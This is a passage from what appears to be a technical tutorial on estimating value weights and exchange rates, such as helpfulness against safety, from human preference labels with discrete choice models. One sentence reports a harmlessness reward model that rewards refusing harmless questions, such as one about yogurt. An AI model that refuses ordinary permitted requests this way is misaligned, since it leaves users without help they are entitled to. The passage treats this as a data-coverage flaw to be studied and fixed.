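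The logit's weights are identified exactly when $F$ has full rank, and so is invertible. $F$ is not invertible if some nonzero change $v$ in the weights satisfies $v \cdot d_j = 0$ for every comparison, because that change alters no utility gap and so no choice probability. The drain answers differ (B minus A) by −3 in helpfulness and +3 in safety. Raising both weights by the same amount leaves the utility gap at 1.2, so comparisons of these answers alone cannot identify the weights. Adding a comparison with differences of +4 in helpfulness and −1 in safety makes $F$ invertible.

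Estimating $K$ weights takes at least $K$ two-option comparisons in which the differences between the options are linearly independent. Bliemer and Rose note that analysts often use two or three times the minimum. Each choice from a menu of $J$ options counts as $J-1$ comparisons toward this minimum. Three-option menus can also help reveal heterogeneity, as the section after next explains.

If all the candidate answers to a prompt are nearly identical in the features the model uses, some directions in feature space cannot be learned, however many pairs people label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) makes this point about training language models on preferences.

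### Correlation between helpfulness and safety

A matrix can have full rank and still give poor estimates. Suppose that the differences in helpfulness and in safety each have a standard deviation of one point and average zero, and that their correlation across comparisons is $r$. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat $p(1-p)$ as 0.25, its largest possible value. With 1,000 comparisons,

$$F = 250\begin{pmatrix}1 & r\\ r & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{so each weight has variance } \frac{1}{250\,(1-r^2)}.$$

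Correlation between the two values multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by $1/(1-r^2)$. The table also gives the standard error of the exchange rate when the true weights are 0.4 and 0.8.

| Correlation of the differences | Standard error of each weight | Comparisons needed to match zero correlation | Standard error of the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 1,000 | 0.35 |
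| 0.5 | 0.073 | 1,333 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.145 | 5,263 | 1.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.448 | 50,251 | 3.36 |
| −0.9 | 0.145 | 5,263 | 0.43 |

With a correlation of 0.9, the more helpful answer is usually the safer one too, so the choices barely show which attribute determined them. If the fit overstates one weight, it tends to understate the other, which causes a large error in their ratio. With a correlation of −0.9, most comparisons are trade-offs. The individual weights are just as uncertain, but their errors go in the same direction and largely cancel in the ratio. Trade-offs are therefore good for estimating an exchange rate, as long as their terms vary, which they did not in A against B.

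### Lopsided and dominated pairs

A larger attribute difference increases $d_j d_j^{\top}$ but makes the choice more certain, which reduces $p(1-p)$. Suppose two answers differ in only one attribute. If the better answer leads by 1 unit of utility, it wins 73% of the time, and the comparison contributes 0.20 units of information about the weight. With a lead of 2.4, it wins 92% of the time and the comparison contributes 0.44, the maximum. With a lead of 6, it wins 99.8% of the time and the comparison contributes only 0.09.

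*Dominated* pairs, in which one answer is better on every attribute, are even less useful for estimating an exchange rate. If an answer is three points better on both helpfulness and safety, it wins 97% of the time, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.026, compared with 0.178 for the original drain comparison. The little information such a pair provides is about the sum of the two weights, not their ratio. Dominated pairs are still useful for checking whether labelers are paying attention.

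One very strong attribute can make most comparisons uninformative about the others. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each make 10,000 choices between two fictional immigration applicants, described by nine randomly generated attributes. GPT-4 almost always rejected applicants who had once entered the United States without authorisation. When only one applicant had such a record, the choice revealed almost nothing about how GPT-4 weighed, say, education against job experience. To measure that trade-off, a researcher would give both applicants the same entry history.

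### D-optimal design

In *D-optimal design*, the analyst looks for the set of comparisons with the largest determinant of $F$, which gives the smallest joint confidence region for the weights. Researchers usually report the *D-error*, $\det(F)^{-1/K}$, where lower is better. The analyst first chooses the attributes and their levels and lists every comparison they allow. The analyst then guesses the weights and uses them to calculate a probability $p_j$ for each comparison and, from that, its contribution to $F$. Finally, the analyst adds up the contributions for a trial set, calculates the determinant, and swaps comparisons in and out until the determinant stops rising.

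Suppose the guessed weights are 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety, and the budget is 1,000 comparisons, split evenly between two kinds. Each pair of numbers gives the differences in helpfulness and safety, in that order.

| Two kinds of comparison | D-error | Standard error of the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| (−3, +3) and (+4, −1) | 0.0011 | 0.10 |
| (−3, +3) and (+3, +3) | 0.0016 | 0.18 |
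| (+3, 0) and (0, +3) | 0.0019 | 0.22 |

Estimating the exchange rate to a given precision takes about five times as many comparisons with the one-attribute pairs in the last row as with the two trade-offs in the first. Choosing comparisons for real problems requires software. Bliemer and Rose give an example with three attributes of laptops at three levels each, which allows 729 possible questions and about 204 trillion different sets of six. Search algorithms therefore find a good design without proving that it is the best. Bliemer and Rose also describe *C-efficient* designs, which minimise the variance of a chosen function of the weights, such as an exchange rate, instead of the size of the joint region.

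The guess is unavoidable because $F$ depends on the choice probabilities, which depend on the weights the study is meant to estimate. Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal designs for discrete choice models via graph Laplacians*, call such designs "locally optimal" because they are optimal only for the guessed weights. If the true weights were 2.0 and 2.4 instead, the more helpful answer would be chosen in the (+4, −1) comparison 99.6% of the time, and each comparison of this kind would yield about 1/58 of the information expected.

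A cautious analyst can set all the guesses to zero. Every probability is then one half, so the algorithm treats a dominated pair as an even choice. In the laptop example, a standard nine-question design that was optimal under this assumption had two questions in which one laptop was better on every attribute. A search that excluded such questions found a design with a slightly lower D-error, 0.0272 against 0.0287. *Bayesian* designs, such as those in *Constructing Bayesian Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Experiments by Simulated Annealing* (2024), average the criterion over a range of plausible weights. Analysts usually run a pilot and then redesign. For the pilot, Bliemer and Rose suggest about a tenth of the final sample, and de Bekker-Grob and colleagues suggest 20 to 40 respondents.

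The same mathematics can make training reward models more efficient. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the D-optimal criterion to a reward model's last layer. This criterion favours pairs that have varied features and are not trivial to judge. Han and colleagues instead minimise the expected loss in the trained language model's quality. In simulations, their design did almost as well with a reference guess at the parameters as with the true values. Picking pairs from the answers the model was most likely to produce did poorly. On a pool of 160,800 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers more often when the training half was chosen by the design than when it was arbitrary. These results concern the final model's quality, so a developer who wants the exchange rate between two values should optimise the design for estimating that rate.

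### Attributes left out of the model

Labelers also respond to things the analyst hasn't scored. Suppose each extra 100 words in an answer gives them 0.2 units of utility, and each extra point of helpfulness comes with 100 extra words. If the model leaves length out, the estimated helpfulness weight includes the effect of length and rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The exchange rate then falls from 2 to 1.33. More data would make these estimates more precise without correcting the error.

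An omitted attribute that is independent of the measured ones does less harm, since it acts as extra noise. If its effect on utility varies about as much as the logit's own noise, the weights shrink by roughly 30%, to about 0.28 and 0.56, and the exchange rate stays close to 2. The analyst could still mistake the smaller weights for weaker values.

Preference data contain many candidates for such attributes. *BA-DPO* (2026) estimates that in MultiPref, a dataset of human judgements, a formatted answer beats an unformatted one at odds of about 2.7 to 1. This estimate uses only the 26.4% of judgements in which exactly one answer had formatting. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some reward models favour the style of particular language models. This sensitivity was associated with about 1% of the variation in reward ranks on average, but with 4% to 16% for individual models.

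Matching answers on length, or adding length to the utility function, removes the bias caused by length but not the bias caused by features that correlate with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single feature can shift optimisation towards others that correlate with it. It also cites evidence that two methods of reducing the influence of length made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Some length is part of what makes an answer helpful. Once length has its own term, the helpfulness weight measures the value of help at a fixed length, which may not be what the developer wanted to measure.

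### Designed experiments and found data

In a designed experiment, the researcher controls how the attributes vary. Buchanan and Foster, for example, varied the return and risk of investments independently across the menus they gave language models. In most preference data for AI training, however, a model generated the answers and nobody planned how they would differ, so the comparisons cover only the trade-offs that the model happens to produce.

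Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how narrow that coverage can be. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries about answers that leaned towards secular or traditional values, and towards self-expression or economic and physical security. People's choices varied widely within every country, but almost all the English answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60% to 80% of cases, four answers sampled from the same model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards security, so a labeler choosing among them could not reveal a preference for the missing kind of answer.

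To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four answers that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. They then had GPT-4o label the data according to one value at a time and fine-tuned models on its choices. Models tuned on ordinary answers beat the originals on the chosen value only about half the time, while those tuned on the varied answers did so 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the comparisons, not what human labelers would have taught it. Varied answers can also introduce new correlations, for instance if the traditional answers are warmer in tone.

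A reward model can make serious errors where its training data lack contrast. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that a harmlessness reward model for Anthropic's HH-RLHF data rewards refusing to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A second reward model, held out of training, penalises the same refusals. If the training data rarely compare a refusal with a useful answer to a harmless question, they can't separate refusing from being safe.

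Found data also seldom include comparisons across domains. Labelers choose between answers to the same prompt, so anything that is the same for both answers cancels out. Their choices cannot show whether a good answer about medicine is worth more than a good poem. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, observe that someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes has not revealed which preference is stronger. They use response times as further evidence, assuming that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. They compare times only within similar groups, such as one labeler's choices.

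The same problem arises with values when one batch of comparisons varies only helpfulness and another varies only safety. $F$ has full rank, but the estimated ratio of their weights still depends on the assumption that both batches are equally noisy. Comparisons that trade helpfulness directly against safety can check that assumption. The choice of comparisons matters even more when labelers attend closely to some and skim others. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), no single reward may then fit all their choices, and the one that training recovers depends partly on which comparisons they saw.

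Weights estimated from designed comparisons may overstate how much an attribute matters in ordinary answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared ordinary training data with pairs edited to differ in one feature, and found that the features correlated differently with human choices in the two sets. The paper suggests that isolating a feature makes people notice it more.

### Ties, opt-outs and the number of choices

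Many labeling tools include a "tie" button. In a simple model, the labeler presses it whenever the two total utilities are within some threshold of each other. With a threshold of 0.5, labelers would call 18% of the A against B comparisons a tie. Discarding the ties from both kinds of drain comparison raises the estimated weights from 0.4 and 0.8 to about 0.49 and 0.98. The exchange rate barely changes, but the labelers look more decisive than they are. Estimating the threshold along with the weights avoids this.

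An *opt-out*, such as "neither answer is acceptable", measures how good an answer has to be for the labeler to accept it, which forced choices cannot measure. But when a labeler opts out, their response does not directly show which of the two answers they prefer. Bliemer and Rose report that choices with and without an opt-out can give very different results, although one study found no difference in exchange rates. Asking labelers to pick one of the two answers, and then to say whether they would accept it, collects both kinds of information.

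The number of choices needed depends on the question. A popular rule of thumb sets the minimum number of respondents at $500c/(ta)$, where $c$ is the largest number of levels of any attribute, $t$ the number of questions per person and $a$ the number of options per question. For the osteoporosis study, with four levels, 16 questions and three options, the rule gives 42. de Bekker-Grob and colleagues calculated what the study would need for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the 5% level. Three patients would be enough for nausea, but distinguishing an injection every four months from a monthly tablet would take 190. Their formula is

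$$N > \left(\frac{(z_{1-\beta} + z_{1-\alpha})\,s}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the effect, $s$ is the standard error that a single respondent would give, and the two $z$ values are 0.84 and 1.64 for these targets. For an exchange rate, the analyst can read the standard error off the planned design. The best design in the table above gives 0.10 with 1,000 comparisons, so halving that takes 4,000. These calculations treat choices as independent, and linked choices from a few labelers contain less information about the wider population.

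### A checklist before collecting labels

1. Define each attribute's levels in words, and have several people score a sample to see how far they agree.
2. Record the range of every attribute, so that readers can convert weights into importance.
3. List what else might sway the choice, such as length, formatting or tone. Match the answers on it, vary it independently, or score it.
4. Calculate $F$ for the planned comparisons and confirm that it has full rank for every weight in the model.
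5. Check the correlations between attribute differences, and add comparisons that break any above about 0.9.
6. Remove most dominated pairs, and any pair that one answer should win more than about 95% of the time.
7. Include direct trade-offs between the values of interest, on more than one set of terms.
8. Randomise which answer comes first (language models should see each pair in both orders) and estimate a separate effect for position.
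9. Decide how to model ties and opt-outs before offering them.
10. Run a pilot, replace the guessed weights with the estimates, and recalculate the design and the sample size.

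## Comparing weights between people, groups or models

A developer may want to know whether two groups of labelers hold different values, for instance before merging their data. As with the two agents compared earlier, a lower safety weight in one group may reflect less concern for safety or noisier choices. For this reason, *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda* compared four kinds of trainee by willingness to pay rather than raw weights.

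Suppose three groups of labelers compare pairs of answers that differ by one point in helpfulness, safety or accuracy. Each group makes 400 choices of each kind.

| | Staff | Contractors | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the answer with one more helpfulness point | 73% | 64% | 64% |
| Picks the answer with one more safety point | 88% | 72% | 60% |
| Picks the answer with one more accuracy point | 82% | 68% | 68% |
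| Weights on helpfulness, safety and accuracy | 0.99, 1.99, 1.52 | 0.58, 0.94, 0.75 | 0.58, 0.41, 0.75 |
| The same weights divided by those of staff | 1, 1, 1 | 0.58, 0.47, 0.50 | 0.58, 0.20, 0.50 |
| Helpfulness points per safety point (standard error) | 2.0 (0.27) | 1.6 (0.35) | 0.7 (0.22) |

Judging by the raw weights alone, contractors and volunteers both care less than staff about everything, but the exchange rates show a clear difference from staff only for volunteers. The gap in exchange rates between staff and contractors is 0.36 (standard error 0.45), which sampling error could easily produce. The gap between staff and volunteers is 1.3 (standard error 0.35), which is much harder to attribute to chance.

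### The Swait-Louviere test

Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a test in 1993 that compares all the weights at once. The analyst estimates each group's weights separately and plots one set against the other. If the groups differ only in noise, the points fall near a straight line through the origin, and its slope is the *relative scale*. The contractors' weights are all about half those of staff, so the points lie close to a line with slope 0.5. Two of the volunteers' weights lie near the same line, but their safety weight is far below it.

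The analyst then fits a pooled model, in which staff have weights $\beta$ and the other group has weights $\lambda\beta$, with $\lambda$ free. A third model also fixes $\lambda$ at 1. The table gives twice the drop in log-likelihood from the separate fits.

| Model | Free parameters | Staff and contractors | Staff and volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate fits | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Same weights, free relative scale | 4 | 0.6 | 14.2 |
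| Same weights, same scale | 3 | 61.4 | 113.6 |

The second model has two fewer parameters than the separate fits. If the groups share their weights, its statistic exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. The statistic for contractors is 0.6, so the test does not reject shared weights. Their estimated relative scale is 0.50, with a standard error of 0.05. The analyst can now test equal scale by comparing the last two rows. The difference is 60.8, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84 for one parameter, so contractors' choices are noisier. An analyst who went straight to the last row would have seen 61.4 and might have concluded that contractors hold different values.

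When groups of volunteers fail the test of equal weights, the procedure stops, because a single relative scale has no clear meaning if their weights are not proportional. In *Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention*, the test rejected equal preferences between participants in South Africa and Zimbabwe, with a statistic of 44.47. The researchers therefore could not test for a difference in scale and modelled the two countries separately.

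Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The contractors' exchange rate could still be more than a point below the staff's, and cutting the standard error of the gap to 0.1 would take about 8,000 choices of each kind per group. A group that guesses also passes. Labelers who picked the better answer 52%, 49% and 51% of the time would score about 0.9 against staff, with a relative scale near 0.01, so they would appear to share the staff's values but choose very noisily. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, showed this with 5,000 simulated datasets in which one group chose at random. They recommend reporting every group's scale, along with its weights multiplied by that scale. Checking that each group's choices depend on the attributes at all also helps.

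### When only one attribute varies

If the developer had collected only the safety comparisons, the only estimates would be the three groups' safety weights of 1.99, 0.94 and 0.41. A pooled model with a free relative scale would then fit any two groups perfectly, because it would have two parameters for two choice shares. The test needs at least two attributes, and with exactly two it checks whether the groups have the same exchange rate.

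Some ambiguity remains even with three attributes. If the volunteers' scale is half the staff's, their underlying safety weight is about 0.8, compared with 2 for staff, and their other weights are about the same as the staff's. If their scale is a fifth of the staff's, they care just as much about safety and put between two and three times as much weight on helpfulness and accuracy. Both explanations give identical choice probabilities in every menu, so choice data can't be used to tell which is right, although the first is simpler because only one weight changes.

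The unit of the exchange rate can hide the same ambiguity. Hess shows that, unlike a pure scale effect, a change in sensitivity to the attribute used as the unit shifts every ratio measured in that unit by the same factor. If a group's helpfulness weight halves, its safety and accuracy weights both double when measured in points of helpfulness, although the ratio between safety and accuracy does not change. Comparing the ratios in more than one unit reveals this pattern.

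### Rationality parameters in reward learning

Reward learning has its own version of relative scale, with one parameter for each labeler. The probability that labeler $i$ picks answer $y$ over answer $y'$ is

$$P_i(y \text{ over } y') = \sigma\big(\lambda_i\,[r(y) - r(y')]\big).$$

All labelers share the reward $r$, and $\lambda_i$ is called rationality, reliability or competence. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), $\lambda_i$ ranges from 1 for an ideal worker, through 0 for a spammer who clicks at random, to $-1$ for an adversary who reverses the true preference. Many platforms measure reliability with test questions that have known answers. The paper's method needs no such questions because it alternates between two estimates. It estimates how closely each worker's choices follow the current rewards, then re-estimates the rewards, giving each comparison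 a weight that grows with the square of the worker's $\lambda_i$. The new estimate ignores a spammer's choices and reverses an adversary's.

To set the scale, the researchers fix the spread of the rewards at 1. The sign also requires an assumption, because reversing the sign of every reward and every $\lambda_i$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Without one, we cannot tell from the comparisons alone whether the majority or the minority is adversarial.

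The model cannot represent labelers who weigh values differently. Suppose most labelers weigh helpfulness at 0.4 and safety at 0.8, while one labeler has these weights reversed and is just as consistent as the rest. In half the comparisons, one answer is three points safer but three points less helpful than the other; in the other half, one answer is three points better on both. The best-fitting $\lambda_i$ for this labeler is about 0.46, which makes them look less than half as reliable as the majority. With only the first kind of comparison, $\lambda_i$ would be −1 and the labeler would look like an adversary. Reward training would then discount or reverse the choices of people whose values differ from the majority's.

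The same risk arises when reliability depends on personal characteristics. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model a labeler's scale as a function of context such as age or gender, and fix part of that function in advance so that the data can identify the rest. If older and younger labelers hold different values, a model with one shared reward can only represent this as a difference in scale. Running a Swait-Louviere test on the age groups first would show whether a difference in noise alone can explain their different choices.

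### Noise that differs by topic

Using a single $\lambda_i$ also assumes that a labeler is equally reliable on every topic. Liu and colleagues note in their survey of RLHF that the same person may judge some types of prompt well and others badly. This can distort the exchange rate, as can any noise that differs between batches of comparisons. For example, a contractor might have underlying weights of 1 on helpfulness and 2 on safety, with a scale of 1 on coding prompts and 0.2 on medical ones. If the helpfulness comparisons all come from coding prompts and the safety comparisons from medical ones, the estimated weights are 1 and 0.4, which gives an exchange rate of 0.4 instead of 2.

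Estimating a separate scale for each combination of labeler and topic solves the problem only if both attributes vary within each topic. Otherwise, only the product of the safety weight and the medical scale can be estimated, as in the one-attribute case.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the noise differ for every prompt and answer, and shows that comparisons alone then cannot identify both the reward and the noise. It solves this by also having people judge whether each answer's utility exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. With reward $r$ and Gaussian noise of size $s$, the share of people who say it exceeds threshold $\tau_k$ is $\Phi\big((r-\tau_k)/s\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. If the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "excellent", an answer that 84% call acceptable and 50% call excellent has a reward of 1 and noise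 of 1. If the shares are 69% and 50%, the reward is still 1 but the noise is 2. The calculation assumes that everyone means the same thing by "acceptable" and "excellent".

### Repeated questions and response times

A developer could also collect evidence about how strong a preference is, most simply by asking the same labeler the same question several times. If a labeler picks B over A 73% of the time, B's utility exceeds A's by about 1 for that labeler, in units of their own noise. Repeated answers help distinguish a labeler who wavers from a group that disagrees, which is impossible with a single answer per person. They still don't show whether a consistent labeler has a strong preference or low noise, and labelers who remember their earlier answers will look more consistent than they are.

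Response times add information because people tend to decide faster when the options are further apart in utility. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the result that an analyst can't infer anything about average utility from choice shares without assuming something about the noise. In the paper's example, a person whose attitude to risk varies between occasions chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of 20. The person takes the sure payment 60% of the time, yet the lottery has the higher average utility, by about 0.05, because the utility gap is large on some of the occasions when the person prefers the lottery.

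Their condition for inferring a preference for B over A without assuming a shape for the noise is

$$p_B\,F_B(t) \ge p_A\,F_A(t) \quad \text{for every time } t,$$

where $p_B$ is the share of choices that go to B and $F_B(t)$ is the share of those choices made by time $t$. In other words, B must be ahead of A at every moment as the answers come in. In the lottery example, the largest gaps favour the lottery, so the lottery leads early and the sure payment leads at the end. Neither option meets the condition, and the analyst avoids the wrong conclusion.

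If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two preferences is stronger. The comparison requires a specific percentile of the times taken to choose the option chosen more often, rather than the mean. That percentile is the other option's share of choices divided by the share of the option chosen more often. Suppose a labeler picks C over A 80% of the time and C over B 60% of the time. The percentiles are 0.2/0.8, or the 25th, for the first pair and 0.4/0.6, or the 67th, for the second. If the time at that percentile is 4 seconds for the first pair and 9 seconds for the second, C's lead over A is larger than its lead over B. The labeler therefore prefers B to A, even if they never compared the two.

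These results concern one person who makes the same choice many times, which is rare in labeling. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) extend them to groups in which each person answers once. At each moment, they take the share of the group that has chosen B so far and subtract the share that has chosen A. If this lead is at least as large in one group as in another at every moment, the first group prefers B more strongly. They checked the method on questions with a known answer, such as which of two lines is longer, and then applied it to a representative sample in the United Kingdom. On almost 40% of the questions, it contradicted a significant difference in choice shares, which they read as a warning of possible false positives. On some of these questions, people may give the answer they think is socially acceptable. The method can fail to support a difference in choice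 shares but cannot reverse it, because it also requires the larger lead once everyone has answered.

The method assumes that strength of preference affects response time in the same way in both groups. This is doubtful if, for example, one group is older and slower, and Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani advise adjusting for such differences. But the adjustment assumes that none of the slowness comes from weaker preferences.

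### Strength signals in reward models

ResponseRank (Kaufmann and colleagues, December 2025) assumes much less because it compares response times only within a *stratum*, such as one labeler's choices. It trains the reward model to give quicker choices in a stratum larger reward gaps between the options. In simulations where labelers differed in speed, it matched an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model with 61% to 83% of the data.

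The results on real labels were less favourable to response times. Kaufmann and colleagues compared three signals of preference strength on MultiPref, which contains choices by 227 crowdworkers, with four judgements of each pair.

| Signal of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four labelers | 3.0 percentage points better |
| Labeler's own rating, "slight" or "clear" | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
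| Response time, ranked within each labeler | Performed poorly |

The recorded times may have been a bad measure because they included the time labelers spent rating strength and writing justifications. Developers could avoid this by recording when a labeler makes the choice, before any follow-up questions. Agreement was the most useful signal, and with it the reward model reached the ordinary model's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement measures how consistently a group chooses the same option. Four people with a mild preference and little noise can agree as often as four with a strong preference and a lot of noise.

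### Comparing utility between persons

Suppose one labeler picks B over A 88% of the time, a utility gap of 2 in units of that labeler's noise, and another picks A over B 73% of the time, a gap of 1 in units of their own noise. If both have the same amount of noise, B gives the larger total utility. If the second labeler has three times as much noise, their gap is 3 in the first labeler's units, and A gives the larger total. Both cases produce the same choice rates, so the developer can't tell them apart by repeating the question.

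Response times don't put different people's utilities on a common scale. If one person's utilities and noise were all three times as large, but their response times reacted a third as strongly to a given utility gap, their choices and response times would be exactly the same. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani rule this out by assuming that the same function relates utility gaps to response times for everyone, and they state that their interpretation of group welfare requires comparable units of utility. Threshold questions have the same problem, because one person's "excellent" may be three times as far from "acceptable" as another's. ResponseRank provides no link between people when each stratum contains only one labeler.

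To add up utilities, a developer therefore has to choose a common unit. For example, the developer can scale each person's utilities so that everyone has the same amount of noise, the same distance between two thresholds, or the same range from worst answer to best. An ordinary pooled reward model gives everyone the same noise by default, so consistent labelers have more influence than hesitant ones. The developer cannot find the right unit by collecting more labels, because the choice is partly a judgement about how much each person should count.

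Exchange rates avoid the problem only because they measure relative rather than absolute weights. If staff and contractors would both give up two points of helpfulness for one of safety, they agree on the trade-off, but a point of helpfulness may still matter far more to one group than to the other.

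## What data reveal how weights differ across a population

The comparison of staff, contractors and volunteers gave each group a single set of weights. People within a group differ too, and a developer may need to know by how much. Suppose labelers choose a warm, chatty answer over a plain one half the time. This could mean that none of them cares about warmth, so either style will do, or that half like it and half dislike it, so any single style will put off half the users.

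A *mixed logit* describes such a population. Each person chooses by an ordinary logit with their own weights $\beta$, and these weights follow a distribution $f$ across people. When two answers differ by $d$, the share of people who pick the first one is the average of everyone's choice probabilities:

$$P(d) = \int \sigma(\beta \cdot d)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta.$$

The distribution of weights is identified if no other distribution gives the same choice shares in every menu. Whether this holds depends on how many options each menu has and whether the analyst knows which choices came from the same person.

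### One binary choice per person

If each person makes only one choice between two options, the distribution is not identified, even with infinitely many people. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove this with a population in which half the people have weights $b$ and half have $-b$. Because $\sigma(-z) = 1 - \sigma(z)$, the share who pick the first answer is

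$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(b \cdot d) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-b \cdot d) = \tfrac12.$$

The split is 50–50 for every comparison and every $b$. Labelers who feel strongly about warmth in opposite directions therefore produce the same data as labelers who don't care about it.

Binary choices reveal the mean weight. The slope of the logistic curve at a tie is ¼, so a small utility gap $z$ in favor of an option raises a person's probability of choosing it from ½ to about ½ + $z$/4. The share of people choosing that option therefore rises by about a quarter of the mean gap. If answers with an extra 0.1 points of safety are chosen 52% of the time, the mean safety weight is 4 × 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.8. The calculation needs comparisons close to a tie, and people's weights must not depend on which comparison they see. With gaps this small, estimating the mean weight with a standard error of 0.05 takes 160,000 comparisons.

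The ratio of two mean weights generally differs from the average of individual exchange rates. If half the labelers weigh helpfulness at 0.4 and safety at 0.8, and the other half do the reverse, the ratio of the means is 1, but the individual ratios of safety to helpfulness are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25.

Without measured attributes, an analyst cannot recover even averages from single comparisons. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, let each user have any utility for each AI model, so an analyst cannot adjust attributes to bring two models close to a tie. Suppose 60% of users prefer model M by 2 units and 40% prefer model N by 4. N has the higher average utility, but M wins 54% of the votes because a strong preference counts as only one vote. Aiyer and Shao show that ranking models by average utility requires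 each user to repeat the same comparison. The number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average utility between two models.

### Why a third option helps

The spread of weights would show up in the curvature of the choice probability, and at a two-way tie there is none. Suppose one option leads all the others by $z$, and the others are equal. If $p$ is its choice probability at $z = 0$, then for small $z$ the probability is approximately

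$$p + p(1-p)\,z + \tfrac12\,p(1-p)(1-2p)\,z^2.$$

Averaging over people replaces $z$ with its mean and $z^2$ with its mean square, which depends on the variance. With two options, $p$ = ½, so the second derivative $p(1-p)(1-2p)$ is zero and the variance drops out. People who like the option add exactly as many choices as people who dislike it take away. With three options, $p$ = ⅓ and the second derivative is 2/27, so the variance remains. Because the option starts with a smaller share, people who like it add more choices than people who dislike it take away.

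The table shows the effect when half the labelers like warmth and the other half dislike it just as strongly. The warm answer scores two points higher on warmth than the plain ones.

| Weight on a point of warmth | Picks of the warm answer over one plain answer | Picks of the warm answer over two plain answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everyone | 50% | 33.3% |
| +0.6 for half, −0.6 for half | 50% | 37.7% |
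| +1.2 for half, −1.2 for half | 50% | 44.5% |

### The theorem of Fox and colleagues

Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices can determine the entire distribution of weights, without assuming that it is normal or has any other particular shape. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for AI training, one choice per person is enough under these conditions:

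- Each menu has at least three options.
- The attributes vary continuously, over a range that includes menus where all the options tie.
- People's weights are independent of the menus they see.
- The noise is independent Gumbel noise of the same known size for everyone.
- The moments of the distribution (its mean, mean square and so on) are finite and do not grow too fast.

The proof extends the calculation above to higher derivatives. The first derivative of the choice probability at a tie gives the mean, the second gives the mean square, and each further derivative gives the next moment. At a three-way tie, none of these derivatives is zero. The last condition ensures that only one distribution has those moments. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions meet this condition. The lognormal, which analysts often use to keep a weight positive, does not meet it, so this proof does not cover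 it.

Fox and colleagues need only local variation in attributes, whereas related proofs rely on an attribute with a very wide range. Real labeling data can still fail to meet their conditions. Whole-number scores from 0 to 10 on two attributes are not continuous, and they allow only 220 distinct two-option comparisons. Longer menus allow more, but a finite list of choice shares cannot determine a distribution of weights that could have any shape. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2026) shows that whole-number attributes are enough in principle, but its argument uses whole numbers of any size and menus of any length. In practice, an analyst with coarse scores has to assume a shape for the distribution.

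Weights are plausibly independent of menus when a developer assigns prompts to labelers at random, but less plausibly so when users write their own prompts. If cautious people ask more medical questions, an analyst can't tell whether medical prompts make people value safety more or whether the people who write them already did.

The assumption about noise matters most for the three-option argument. Suppose nobody cares about warmth, but the two plain answers are similar in ways the scores do not capture, so their noise terms have a correlation of about 0.48. The warm answer then wins 37.7% of the time, as in the table's second row. Varying the warmth gap can distinguish differing weights on warmth from correlated noise. If the third answer is no warmer than the other two, it should win one third of the time under differing weights, but still 37.7% of the time under correlated noise.

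Differences in people's noise levels are a smaller problem, because they only multiply all of a person's weights by the same factor. This doesn't change the person's exchange rates, so identifying the distribution of weights also identifies the distribution of exchange rates.

Identification also does not guarantee usable estimates. *Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that under Fox and colleagues' conditions, identification of the distribution function and its percentiles is "necessarily irregular", so standard errors cannot shrink at the usual rate of half for every fourfold increase in data. A developer who needs one of these quantities, such as the share of labelers with a negative weight on warmth, will usually have to assume a family of distributions, and the estimate will depend partly on which family they choose.

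### When binary choices are enough

The third option works by moving the starting point away from one half, and an advantage that everyone values does the same. Suppose all labelers weigh helpfulness at 0.4, and they split evenly between +0.6 and −0.6 on warmth. If the warm answer has three extra points of helpfulness and two of warmth, labelers who like warmth pick it 92% of the time and those who dislike warmth pick it 50% of the time, so it wins 71% overall. It would win 77% if nobody cared about warmth, so binary choices can now distinguish a population that is split on warmth from one that is indifferent to it.

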